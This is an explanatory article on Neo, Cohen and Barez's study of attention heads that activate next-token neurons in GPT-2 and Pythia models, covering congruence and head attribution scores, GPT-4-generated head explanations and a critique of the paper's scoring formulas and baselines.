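# Attention heads that activate next-token neurons: the method and findings of Neo, Cohen and Barez

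## What next-token neurons are and why their inputs were studied

A next-token neuron is a unit inside a language model that makes one particular word more likely to come next when it fires. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what makes these neurons fire. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current position, and found heads that activate a given neuron only in certain contexts, such as a particular phrase. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations.

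Clement Neo worked at Apart Research and Nanyang Technological University, Shay B. Cohen at the University of Edinburgh, and Fazl Barez at Apart Research and the University of Oxford. The paper appeared in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. It covers five models. Three are the Small (124 million parameters), Medium (355 million) and Large (774 million) versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other two, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, belong to Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studies like this one. Most of the detailed results concern GPT-2 Large.

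### How a transformer predicts a token

All five models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token that begins a word usually includes the space before it, so " an" and "an" are different tokens. The model first turns each input token into a vector called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

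The revisions are additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

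$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$

$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$

where $h$ is the residual stream. Because everything adds up, a researcher can take the stream apart again and ask how much each component put into it. The model also rescales the stream before each component uses it, a step with the name layer normalisation. Most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, and what remains is a scale factor that differs from one input to the next.

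The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At the current position, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point, and the weights sum to one. It extracts a vector from each of those positions, takes the weighted average, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current stream. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic function as moving information, and point out that two separate sets of parameters determine where the information comes from and what gets moved.

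The MLP works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small, and each has two weight vectors as long as the residual stream. The input weights determine when the neuron fires. Its activation is

$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$

where $x$ is the (rescaled) stream, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The output weights determine what the neuron does: it adds $a \, w_{out}$ to the stream. Many newer models give each neuron a second input vector that gates the first, but GPT-2 and Pythia have this plain form.

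An MLP has no access to other positions, so any information about earlier words that affects a neuron's activation must have reached its position through attention heads, either directly or through other neurons in between. Explaining why a neuron fires in one context and not in another therefore requires looking at the heads.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final stream with the embedding of each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

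$z_t = e_t \cdot x$

The result, $z_t$, is the token's logit. Finally, the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

### Reading a neuron through its output weights

The same dot product gives a neuron's direct effect on the prediction. If a neuron adds $a \, w_{out}$ to the stream, it changes the logit of token $t$ by $a \, (w_{out} \cdot e_t)$, leaving aside the final rescaling and anything that later layers do. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) based a method on this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The factor $w_{out} \cdot e_t$ depends only on the model's weights, and it ranks the whole vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each token. The activation $a$ depends on the input and scales all these effects together.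 Adding to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every unaffected token, so a rise of 2 multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

To test whether people could interpret such rankings, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-ranked tokens. They could assign 37% of these tokens to some concept in GPT-2, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". Because the neurons mostly promoted loose groups of words like these, Geva and colleagues concluded that they represent general concepts more than specific tokens.

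A next-token neuron is one whose output weights align closely with the embedding of a single token, so its firing amounts to adding that token's embedding to the residual stream. Neo and colleagues measure this alignment with a congruence score, the largest dot product between the neuron's output weights and any token's embedding. Such neurons are a minority. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or promote several unrelated things, and for that reason much of the field now analyses other units. Researchers still interpret weights through the vocabulary, however. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 into several directions and interpret each one by the tokens it favours.

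### The "an" neuron

The idea of a neuron for one token came out of a small project. In February 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo published the results of a weekend hackathon in which they had asked how GPT-2 comes to output " an" instead of " a". The right article depends on the word after it, which the model has not yet produced. (For newer models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, have since traced the article to an internal forecast of that word.)

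Miller and Neo had trouble finding a prompt on which " an" was the top prediction, so they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompt describes someone who climbs a pear tree and picks a pear, then climbs an apple tree and "picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the pear sentence, the model ranked continuations such as "picked up" higher.

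They then used activation patching. They ran the apple prompt and saved the output of every component, then ran the same prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", on which the model prefers " a". During this second run, they replaced one component's output with the saved one and measured how much of the original gap between the logits of " an" and " a" this restored. Layers 0 and 31 stood out among the MLP layers. Layer 0 matters to GPT-2 on almost any input, so Miller and Neo focused on layer 31 and patched its neurons one by one. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap. The whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing overall on this pair of prompts.

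One pair of prompts is weak evidence for a general role, and other parts of the model had to account for half the gap. Miller and Neo therefore ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through GPT-2 Large and recorded the neuron's activation at each one. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relation was noisy at lower activations. It also rested on few cases, because the model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times in the sample.

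Neuron 892's output weights offer an explanation for the correlation. They have a larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than with that of any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a larger dot product with " an". Miller and Neo called this quantity congruence and used it to search for similar neurons without any patching. One of the first they found was neuron 1921 in layer 28, which they picked for its congruence with " though". Its activation correlated poorly with " though" because it also promotes " however", as they saw from the texts that activated it most strongly. When they instead required the neuron and token to be each other's best match by a clear margin, the five best pairs all showed strong correlations. Any method that names a neuron after its single most congruent token, as the 2024 method does, can therefore miss a second word that the neuron promotes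 just as readily.

Neurons with this role appear in models trained separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Small models and five GPT-2 Medium models that differed, within each size, only in the random numbers from which training started. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in every other model of the same size, meaning a neuron that fired consistently on the same inputs. The neurons' effects on output were much more consistent across models. In all five Medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens became more common from about the middle layer onward, but at the very end neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them. Five Pythia models followed much the same pattern. These prediction neurons are a broader class than next-token neurons, because the set can be all the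 years from 1700 to 2050 or the second-person pronouns. Gurnee and colleagues also found clusters of neurons that affect the same tokens, so a token need not depend on one neuron. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training and found that neurons with counterparts across models tend to persist, especially in the deeper layers, and that removing them changes the predictions significantly.

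### From the neuron to what activates it

Miller and Neo left open what makes a next-token neuron fire. When a reader asked which parts of the model feed into such neurons, Miller and Neo replied that they had looked briefly at the " an" neuron, comparing the residual stream with the neuron's input weights after each layer. The stream did not begin to align with those weights until layer 16, and no single layer accounted for much of the rise, which was part of the reason they did not investigate further.

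They also noticed that the neuron's input weights align with the embedding of " an", though less closely than its output weights do. It seems to act partly as an amplifier, firing when the residual stream already favours " an" and then strengthening that prediction. This matters when tracing such a neuron's inputs, because an attention head that activates the neuron may also raise the token's logit directly, so the head's effect on the prediction need not pass through the neuron.

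By 2024, researchers understood some attention heads well, but mainly heads that copy. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in small models without MLPs. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, extended the finding to larger models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, analyzed a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 Small, which helps the model continue a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to" with "Anna". Some heads steer the "name mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

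In both cases the answer is already in the prompt. Often, though, a model has to predict a word that the context suggests but doesn't contain, such as " go" after "baseball stadiums can come and". Neo and colleagues set out to explain predictions of this kind. They used next-token neurons because a head's output is hard to interpret on its own, and outside the copying cases it seldom corresponds to recognisable words. But if the output helps activate a later neuron that is known to promote " go", then the head is helping to predict " go", and researchers can then describe the contexts in which it does so.

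Neo, Cohen and Barez start with late-layer neurons that have high congruence scores and collect the texts on which each neuron fires most strongly. For each text, they compute how strongly each head's output pushes the neuron to fire, and label a head active if its contribution stands out. They then show GPT-4 texts on which a head was active and texts on which it was not, ask it to explain the difference, and check whether GPT-4 can predict the head's activity on new texts from the explanation alone. Separately, they set a head's output to zero and measure the change in the probability of the neuron's token.

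## Finding the neurons, the prompts and the attention heads

### Choosing neurons by congruence score

The first step uses only the model's weights. For each neuron $i$, Neo and colleagues compute the congruence score

$s_i = \max_{t \in V} \; w^i_{out} \cdot e_t$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $w^i_{out}$ the neuron's output weights and $e_t$ the embedding of token $t$. The token with the largest dot product gives the neuron its label, so the " go" neuron is one whose output weights match " go" better than any other token. Neo and colleagues considered only neurons whose token is a whole word.

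To decide which layers to search, Neo, Cohen and Barez found the best-matching neuron in GPT-2 Large for every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons were in late layers, so they searched the last five and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each, for a total of 200 of the model's 184,320 neurons. They kept the top 20 in the last four layers of GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 1.4B, and the top 20 in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. Late layers suit the method because few components come after them that could alter a neuron's output. But a fixed quota sets no minimum score, so the lowest-ranked neurons kept may match their tokens only weakly.

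Neo and colleagues state that when a neuron with a high score fires strongly, its token is typically the model's top prediction. They cite an appendix as evidence, but that appendix contains the ethics statement. The support comes from Miller and Neo's earlier plots, which covered the " an" neuron and five pairs that passed a stricter test.

Miller and Neo's choice of the dot product also drew an objection. The dot product depends on two lengths as well as an angle:

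$w_{out} \cdot e_t = |w_{out}| \, |e_t| \cos\theta$

A reader of Miller and Neo's post asked why they had not used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle. The length of a neuron's output weights is partly arbitrary, because a model could double the input weights, halve the output weights and get almost the same result. They replied that the dot product enters the logit, so if two neurons point in the same direction and are equally active, the one with longer output weights has more effect. The reader answered that the scale of the input weights should then count too. Miller and Neo accepted this and suggested multiplying the score by the average squared input weight, but the 2024 paper keeps the plain dot product.

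An experiment on GPT-2 Large gives some support to the objection. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) took 1,350 sentences whose next word is a fact, such as a capital or a colour. The model gave the right word an average probability of 7.1%. For each sentence, they set ten MLP neurons to zero, choosing them in different ways. Removing the ten with the longest output weights left the probability at 7.1%. When they chose the neurons that ranked the right word highest in the vocabulary, it fell to 5.8%, and when they also took each neuron's activation on the sentence into account, it fell to 4.0%. Length is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's importance, and any score based on weights alone leaves out how strongly the neuron activates. Neo and colleagues partly make up for this in their second step by studying each neuron only on texts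 that activate it strongly.

The length of a token's embedding can also be misleading. When Avrahamy and colleagues searched neuron weights for directions that favour particular tokens, they had to exclude "glitch tokens", which a model has barely trained on and whose embeddings have extreme lengths. Pythia also has one embedding table for reading tokens in and another for scoring them at the end (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Only the second table gives a neuron's effect on the logits, and Neo and colleagues do not specify which table's embedding they used.

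### Neurons that serve several words

Taking the maximum keeps only the top token, so a neuron that promotes both " though" and " however" gets only one label. Avrahamy and colleagues propose a measure that could flag such neurons. They take the dot product of a neuron's weights with every token's embedding and compute the kurtosis of the results. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest lie close together. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

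Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, uses kurtosis to split a neuron into parts. It rotates the weight vector towards higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and saves the direction it reaches. It then masks the tokens that dominate this direction and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. They tested the results on random neurons from Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. They removed one direction at a time from a neuron's output weights and had the model describe the remaining vector in words. Tokens that belonged to the removed direction appeared 87–90% less often. When a different direction was removed from the same neuron, those tokens appeared 14–24% more often on average.

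Neurons with high congruence scores may be purer than these random ones, since one token has to stand out for the score to be high. But a long output weight vector can also produce a high score. Requiring a minimum kurtosis as well would help to tell these cases apart.

### Choosing and shortening the prompts

In the second step, Neo and colleagues looked for texts that strongly activate each neuron. They ran the model on 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a public collection that includes code, books and academic writing. For each neuron, they recorded $\psi(p)$, its highest activation at any position in prompt $p$, and kept the 20 prompts with the highest values.

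Much of a long text may be irrelevant to the neuron. They therefore cut each prompt from the start for as long as the shortened version $p^*$ satisfies

$\psi(p^*) \ge 0.8 \, \psi(p)$

Neo and colleagues cut one prompt, a news article about plans for a new ballpark in Oakland, to "while baseball stadiums can come and", and the " go" neuron still reached at least 80% of its original activation. After shortening the prompts, they discarded any still longer than 100 tokens, which typically left 15 to 20 prompts per neuron.

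Shortening the prompts makes them easier to compare and shows how much of the earlier text the neuron can do without. But according to the paper's pseudocode, Neo and colleagues shortened the prompts before they scored the heads, so the analysis could miss the contribution of a head that had been drawing on the deleted text. The 100-token limit removes cases in which a neuron depends on text far back. Both choices favour heads that respond to short, fixed phrases, and such heads are prominent among the paper's examples. The shortened prompts also vary widely in length, which later led GPT-4 to some wrong explanations.

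The selection covers only the top 0.2% of prompts for each neuron, and Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may behave differently at lower activations. Avrahamy and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.1, where a description that fits a neuron's highest activations can fit its lower ones less well. They wrote descriptions of neurons from ROTATE's directions and compared them with ones that other researchers had based on the most activating texts. An AI judge decided which description better explained why a neuron fired on a given text. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons. Against a second set of descriptions, which combined top texts with vocabulary rankings, the ROTATE descriptions were nearly tied on the 100 most activating texts but clearly ahead on lower-ranked texts.

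The mix of texts also matters, because a neuron can seem to respond to different things in different datasets, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021. Neo and colleagues counted how many of The Pile's component datasets contributed to the prompts for 50 neuron–head pairs. Every pair had prompts from at least two datasets, and 36 had prompts from four or more, so the patterns they found are unlikely to come from a single kind of text.

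### Scoring the heads

The third step measures how strongly each head pushes the neuron to fire on a given prompt. For head $i$ in layer $k$ and neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, the head attribution score of Neo and colleagues is

$A = h_{i,k} \cdot w_{in}^{j,\ell}$ if $k \le \ell$, and $0$ otherwise

where $h_{i,k}$ is the head's output and $w_{in}^{j,\ell}$ the neuron's input weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product that determines the neuron's activation splits into one term for each head, one for each earlier MLP layer and one for the original embedding, apart from constants. The head attribution score is the head's term.

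Neo and colleagues call a head active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean score of the heads. Suppose nine of a model's ten heads score 0.1 and the other scores 2.1. The mean is 0.3 and the variance is $(9 \times 0.2^2 + 1.8^2)/10 = 0.36$, so the standard deviation is 0.6. The threshold is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.6 = 1.5$, and only the head that scores 2.1 is active.

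The threshold adjusts to each prompt, so the rule needs no fixed cut-off. Normalisation's scale factor also does not change which heads are active, because at any one position it is the same for all heads and rescales every score and the threshold together. But normalisation also multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a learned number, which can change which heads align with the neuron. A researcher has to multiply the input weights by these numbers before taking the dot product. The paper's formula uses plain input weights, and Neo and colleagues do not mention such an adjustment.

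A relative threshold has its own drawbacks. If a second head in the example also scored 2.1, the mean would rise to 0.5, the standard deviation to 0.8 and the threshold to exactly 2.1. Neither head would then count as active, although together they would contribute more to the neuron's activation than the single head did. The rule is less fragile with the 720 heads of GPT-2 Large, but one very high score still raises the threshold for all the others. The rule can also count a head as active when it contributes almost nothing. If every score in the original example were divided by 100, the same head would still count as active.

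An active head is one that raises the neuron's activation unusually strongly compared with other heads. The neuron may still fire without it, because the MLP layers may supply most of the neuron's input or the remaining heads may be enough. The rule also misses heads that act through intermediate components, as well as heads that keep the neuron from firing in the wrong context, which have negative scores. Testing whether a head matters to the prediction requires removing it, which Neo and colleagues did separately.

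### Heads in the neuron's own layer

The condition $k \le \ell$ includes heads in the same layer as the neuron. This is right for GPT-2, where the attention part of a layer adds its output to the stream before the MLP reads it. In Pythia, the two parts run in parallel:

$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$

Biderman and colleagues used this design in all Pythia models because it makes training more efficient. A Pythia neuron therefore receives no input from the heads in its own layer, so the condition should be $k < \ell$.

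Neo and colleagues give a single formula for all their models and mention no change for Pythia. If they applied it as written, then for each neuron they scored 12 heads in Pythia 160M, and 16 in Pythia 1.4B, that have no influence on that neuron. Some of these heads could have counted as active, and their scores would have shifted the threshold for the rest. None of the paper's eight Pythia examples wrongly counts such a head as active, because in each example the head is in an earlier layer than the neuron. It is unknown how many of the other Pythia results are affected. The GPT-2 results do not have this problem.

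### The " as" neuron

The paper illustrates the procedure with neuron 4410 in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large. The neuron's token is " as", and its max-activating prompts include "come up for a vote as early as", "photos dated as far back as", "through a mobile app such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". All four lead up to " as", but the constructions differ.

Neo and colleagues then score the heads on each prompt. They number heads consecutively across the whole model. GPT-2 Large has 20 heads per layer, so head 519 is head 19 in layer 25, counting from zero ($25 \times 20 + 19 = 519$). This head is active on "as early as" and "as far back as" but inactive on "such as" and "so long as". The neuron fires strongly on all four phrases, so other components must be activating it on the last two. The head seems to respond to phrases that give an approximate date or amount.

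The accompanying diagram is partly schematic. It lists a head 738, but the model has only 720 heads, numbered 0 to 719. Another diagram, for a " go" neuron in layer 31, has the same head numbers except that 505 replaces 519. The two diagrams therefore cannot be used to tell which other heads were active.

In another of the paper's examples, head 519 also activates a " number" neuron in layer 31 in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one". Neo and colleagues leave it to future work whether one head can activate several next-token neurons, although head 519 already does so in their own examples. This suggests that they describe a head's effect on one neuron, which may be only part of what the head does.

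### Two other ways to trace a neuron's inputs

Yu and Ananiadou use essentially the same dot product but begin with a particular prediction. They first look for "value" neurons, which directly raise the log probability of the right word in a sentence. They then take the dot product of each component's output with a value neuron's input weights to find the "query" components that activate that neuron. Like Neo and colleagues, they leave normalisation out of their formulas, but they score MLP layers as well as attention.

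A search limited to attention heads can miss important inputs. For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou traced the inputs of the 100 most important MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large. When the answer was a language, a capital or a country, attention layers 26 and 22 contributed most. For numbers, the top three contributors were all MLP layers, and for colours the top two were. The inputs (query neurons) also varied more between sentences than the outputs (value neurons). Among the 300 highest-ranked value neurons, an average of 27.6% recurred in more than half the sentences with the same type of answer, compared with 15.7% for query neurons. This favours scoring the inputs separately for each prompt, as Neo and colleagues do.

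Yu and Ananiadou also tested query neurons by removing them, but at an earlier stage of the process. Their query neurons were MLP neurons in shallow layers that activate units inside the attention heads. Setting the top 1,000 to zero for each sentence reduced the probability of the right word by an average of 95% in both GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. Removing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by 1.1%. The dot product can evidently find inputs that matter as a group, but testing 1,000 neurons at once reveals little about any single component. Most of the query neurons also had no clear meaning in terms of the vocabulary.

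A more recent method replaces the dot product with gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one activation changed slightly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first run the model on an input. They then hold the normalisation factors, the attention weights and part of each activation function at the values from that run, so that the remaining calculation is linear. To score the influence of a source neuron $s$ on a later neuron $t$, they compute

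$v_s \, \dfrac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two activations. A similar formula gives each neuron's effect on the final prediction. Normalisation is thus part of the calculation from the start, and the method takes account of how much the target neuron matters to the output.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". With about 200 neurons working normally and all others held at their average activation, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb form. But starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the preference. Counting only direct influence worked better than including routes through other MLP neurons, which gives some support to direct measures such as the head attribution score.

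They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, and they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model output the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions.

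Arora and colleagues' circuits include attention heads as part of the connections between neurons, so their graphs show which earlier neurons influenced a later one but not which head carried the information. The head attribution score identifies that head, and it requires only one run of the model and one dot product per head.

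## Explaining the heads with GPT-4 and scoring the explanations

To work out what the active heads respond to, Neo and colleagues kept only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's max-activating prompts, or 5 to 15 of 20 prompts. This leaves enough prompts where the head is active and enough where it is inactive to compare them. It also excludes heads that activate the neuron almost every time and heads that respond to one rare phrase.

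### How GPT-4 explains a head and predicts its activity

For each remaining head, Neo, Cohen and Barez gave GPT-4 the neuron's token, a list of prompts on which the head was active, and a list on which it was not. They told GPT-4 that the head helps to predict the token but is active in only some documents, and asked it to explain what makes the head active. The instructions ended with the unfinished sentence "This attention head is active when the document" for GPT-4 to complete. GPT-4 received no sample explanations from other heads.

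To test an explanation, Neo and colleagues collected 10 new max-activating prompts from a separate part of The Pile, in the same way as the first 20. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and a new prompt, asked whether the head would be active, and compared its yes-or-no answers with the head's actual activity.

In its explanations, GPT-4 often quotes the prompts it was given. Its explanation of one head that activates an " only" neuron lists phrases such as "for entertainment purposes only", and a test prompt for that head contains "for illustrative purposes only". GPT-4 could classify such a prompt by matching its wording to the quoted phrases, without relying on the general description.

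### The " way" and " number" heads

The most detailed example is a head that activates a " way" neuron. According to GPT-4, the head responds to "all the way" when the phrase describes a complete path or extent, but not to phrases like "the other way around". GPT-4 correctly classified three prompts on which the head was active and five on which it was not, including one in which buildings "give way". However, all three active prompts contain the words "all the", and none of the inactive ones do. The simpler explanation that the head responds to "all the" would have led to the same predictions, so the test does not support the part about a complete path.

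Two heads activate the " number" neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large. Head 519 is active on phrases such as "peaked at number one", and GPT-4 described its context as ranking or position. Head 548 is active on "mobile number" and "passport number", which GPT-4 described as identification, contact or reference numbers. This pair best illustrates the paper's main idea, that different heads can activate the same neuron for different uses of a word. But the model has to predict " number" before it reads "one", so head 519 must be responding to earlier words such as "peaked at". GPT-4's explanation may be partly based on "one", which comes too late in the text to affect the head.

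Head 519 is also the head from the " as" example, where GPT-4's explanation is about approximate ranges. A reader who saw one explanation would not expect the other. The head may respond to something more general, such as a level on a scale, but the paper does not test whether an explanation for one neuron also applies to another.

Many of the other published examples involve fixed phrases, such as "no choice but" and "Taken together". GPT-4's explanations are sometimes broader than the examples require. It said that a head in Pythia 160M that activates an " about" neuron responds to gaps in knowledge, but both examples contain the phrase "little is known about". For an " or" head in Pythia 1.4B, it listed legal disclaimers, licensing terms and error handling in code, without identifying what they have in common.

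### The head explanation score

Neo and colleagues measure the quality of an explanation with the head explanation score:

$E = \dfrac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{TP}{TP+FP} + \dfrac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$

Here $TP$ is the number of active prompts that GPT-4 labelled active, and $FP$ is the number of inactive prompts that it labelled active. $TN$ is the number of inactive prompts that it labelled inactive, and $FN$ is the number of active prompts that it labelled inactive.

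The paper's text describes the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. But those rates are $TP/(TP+FN)$ and $TN/(TN+FP)$, the shares of active and inactive prompts that GPT-4 recognised. The printed formula instead measures how often GPT-4 was right when it answered "active" and how often it was right when it answered "inactive". The two versions can differ widely, as in these cases with 7 active and 3 inactive prompts:

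| GPT-4's answers | Printed formula | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 active prompts right, 1 of 3 inactive prompts right | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 7 active prompts right, 1 of 3 inactive prompts right | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| "Active" every time | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the first case, $TP = 7$, $FP = 2$, $TN = 1$ and $FN = 0$. The printed formula gives $(7/9 + 1/1)/2 = 0.89$, and the average of the rates is $(7/7 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67$. One more mistake then lowers the printed score by 0.26, because half of the score depends on the one or two prompts that GPT-4 labelled inactive. With only 10 test prompts, an individual head's score is therefore very uncertain.

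If GPT-4 answers "active" every time, the second fraction in the printed formula is 0/0. Neo and colleagues then use the other fraction as the score, here 7/10. An explanation that doesn't separate the prompts at all therefore scores 0.70, while its balanced accuracy (the average of the rates) is 0.50.

This rule for missing answers suggests that the reported results use the printed formula, since only that formula would still need it. The researchers had already removed heads whose test prompts were all active or all inactive, so neither true rate could have a zero denominator.

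A score of 0.5 is also too low a standard for a useful explanation. Random answers would average about 0.5, and always giving the more common answer for each head would score at least as high. If the shares of active test prompts were spread evenly between 25% and 75%, this strategy would average about 0.63. GPT-4 was not told which answer was more common, so it could not have applied the strategy directly. But a vague explanation that seems to fit every prompt would score above 0.5 for any head active on most of them.

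### Results and the random-neuron baseline

As a baseline, Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure in GPT-2 Large with 100 randomly chosen neurons, 20 from each of the last five layers. They compared each model's scores with this baseline using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions.

| Neurons | Mean score | Skew | p-value against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
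| GPT-2 Small | 0.650 | −0.132 | $1.6 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.610 | +0.113 | $4.13 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | −0.132 | $3.2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Pythia 160M | 0.621 | −0.038 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.574 | −0.098 | $8.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons | 0.558 | +0.230 | – |

All five means are above the baseline, but for GPT-2 Large the gap is only 0.017, so choosing next-token neurons makes little difference to how well GPT-4 can explain the heads that activate them. The very low p-value is consistent with this, because a small difference can be statistically significant when there are many heads, and the test responds to the shape of the distributions as well as their averages. Heads that activate the same neuron also share its prompts, so their scores are not fully independent, and the p-values may overstate the evidence.

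The other four comparisons are harder to interpret because they use the same baseline from GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Small's mean is 0.092 above that baseline, but random neurons in GPT-2 Small might also score higher than those in GPT-2 Large. In both families the smaller models have higher means, so model size, or something that varies with it, could account for much of the gap. Settling this would require a baseline of random neurons from each model.

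Neo and colleagues also use the skew of the score distributions. A negative skew means that the longer tail is on the side of low scores, with more heads bunched towards the high end. They describe all the models as negatively skewed, but GPT-2 Medium has a positive skew. It also has a higher mean than GPT-2 Large and Pythia 1.4B, which both have a negative skew. Skew describes a distribution's shape around its own mean, so it is a poor guide to whether explanations beat chance. The researchers acknowledge that skew alone is not enough and add the means and the significance test.

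Neo, Cohen and Barez also tried showing GPT-4 either 10, 20 or 30 prompts per neuron in GPT-2 Large. The mean scores were 0.571, 0.575 and 0.565, with skews of +0.02, −0.13 and −0.05. They chose 20 because it gave the highest mean and the most negative skew. Individual scores are so noisy that these differences are too small to show that 20 is better. But the means vary by up to 0.010, which is more than half the score gap between next-token neurons and random ones.

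### Repeated phrases and prompt length

Some low scores reflect GPT-4's failure to spot a pattern more than the lack of one in the heads. Neo and colleagues found a group of heads that, much like induction heads, were active only when a phrase was repeated and the neuron's token was about to follow. One prompt contained "huge amounts of money to go there" twice, and another repeated "How many minutes are there". GPT-4 missed the repetition and attributed the head's activity to "a more complex context or multiple ideas".

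In other cases, GPT-4 concluded that the head responds to long prompts. The active prompts were longer, but often because of how the researchers had shortened them. If a neuron stays strongly active only when a phrase appears twice, the shortening cannot remove the first occurrence, so the prompt stays long. The researchers shortened the test prompts the same way, so an explanation based on length could predict the head's activity fairly well and earn a good score despite being wrong about the cause.

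GPT-4 did better when the active prompts had a topic or a phrase in common. Repetition within a prompt is harder to spot because the repeated phrase differs from prompt to prompt. Neo and colleagues suggest using more prompts and giving GPT-4 examples of good explanations. A stronger model might also help, but Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to explanations written by a person.

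A more direct remedy is to test explanations with experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations and test them on prompts it wrote. The resulting explanations were better than those produced in a single attempt, both for units in Gemma-2 models and for neurons in another kind of transformer. Such an agent could lengthen a prompt without repeating anything and check whether the head becomes active.

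### The interpretability illusion

An explanation can also seem right only because of the texts researchers happened to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

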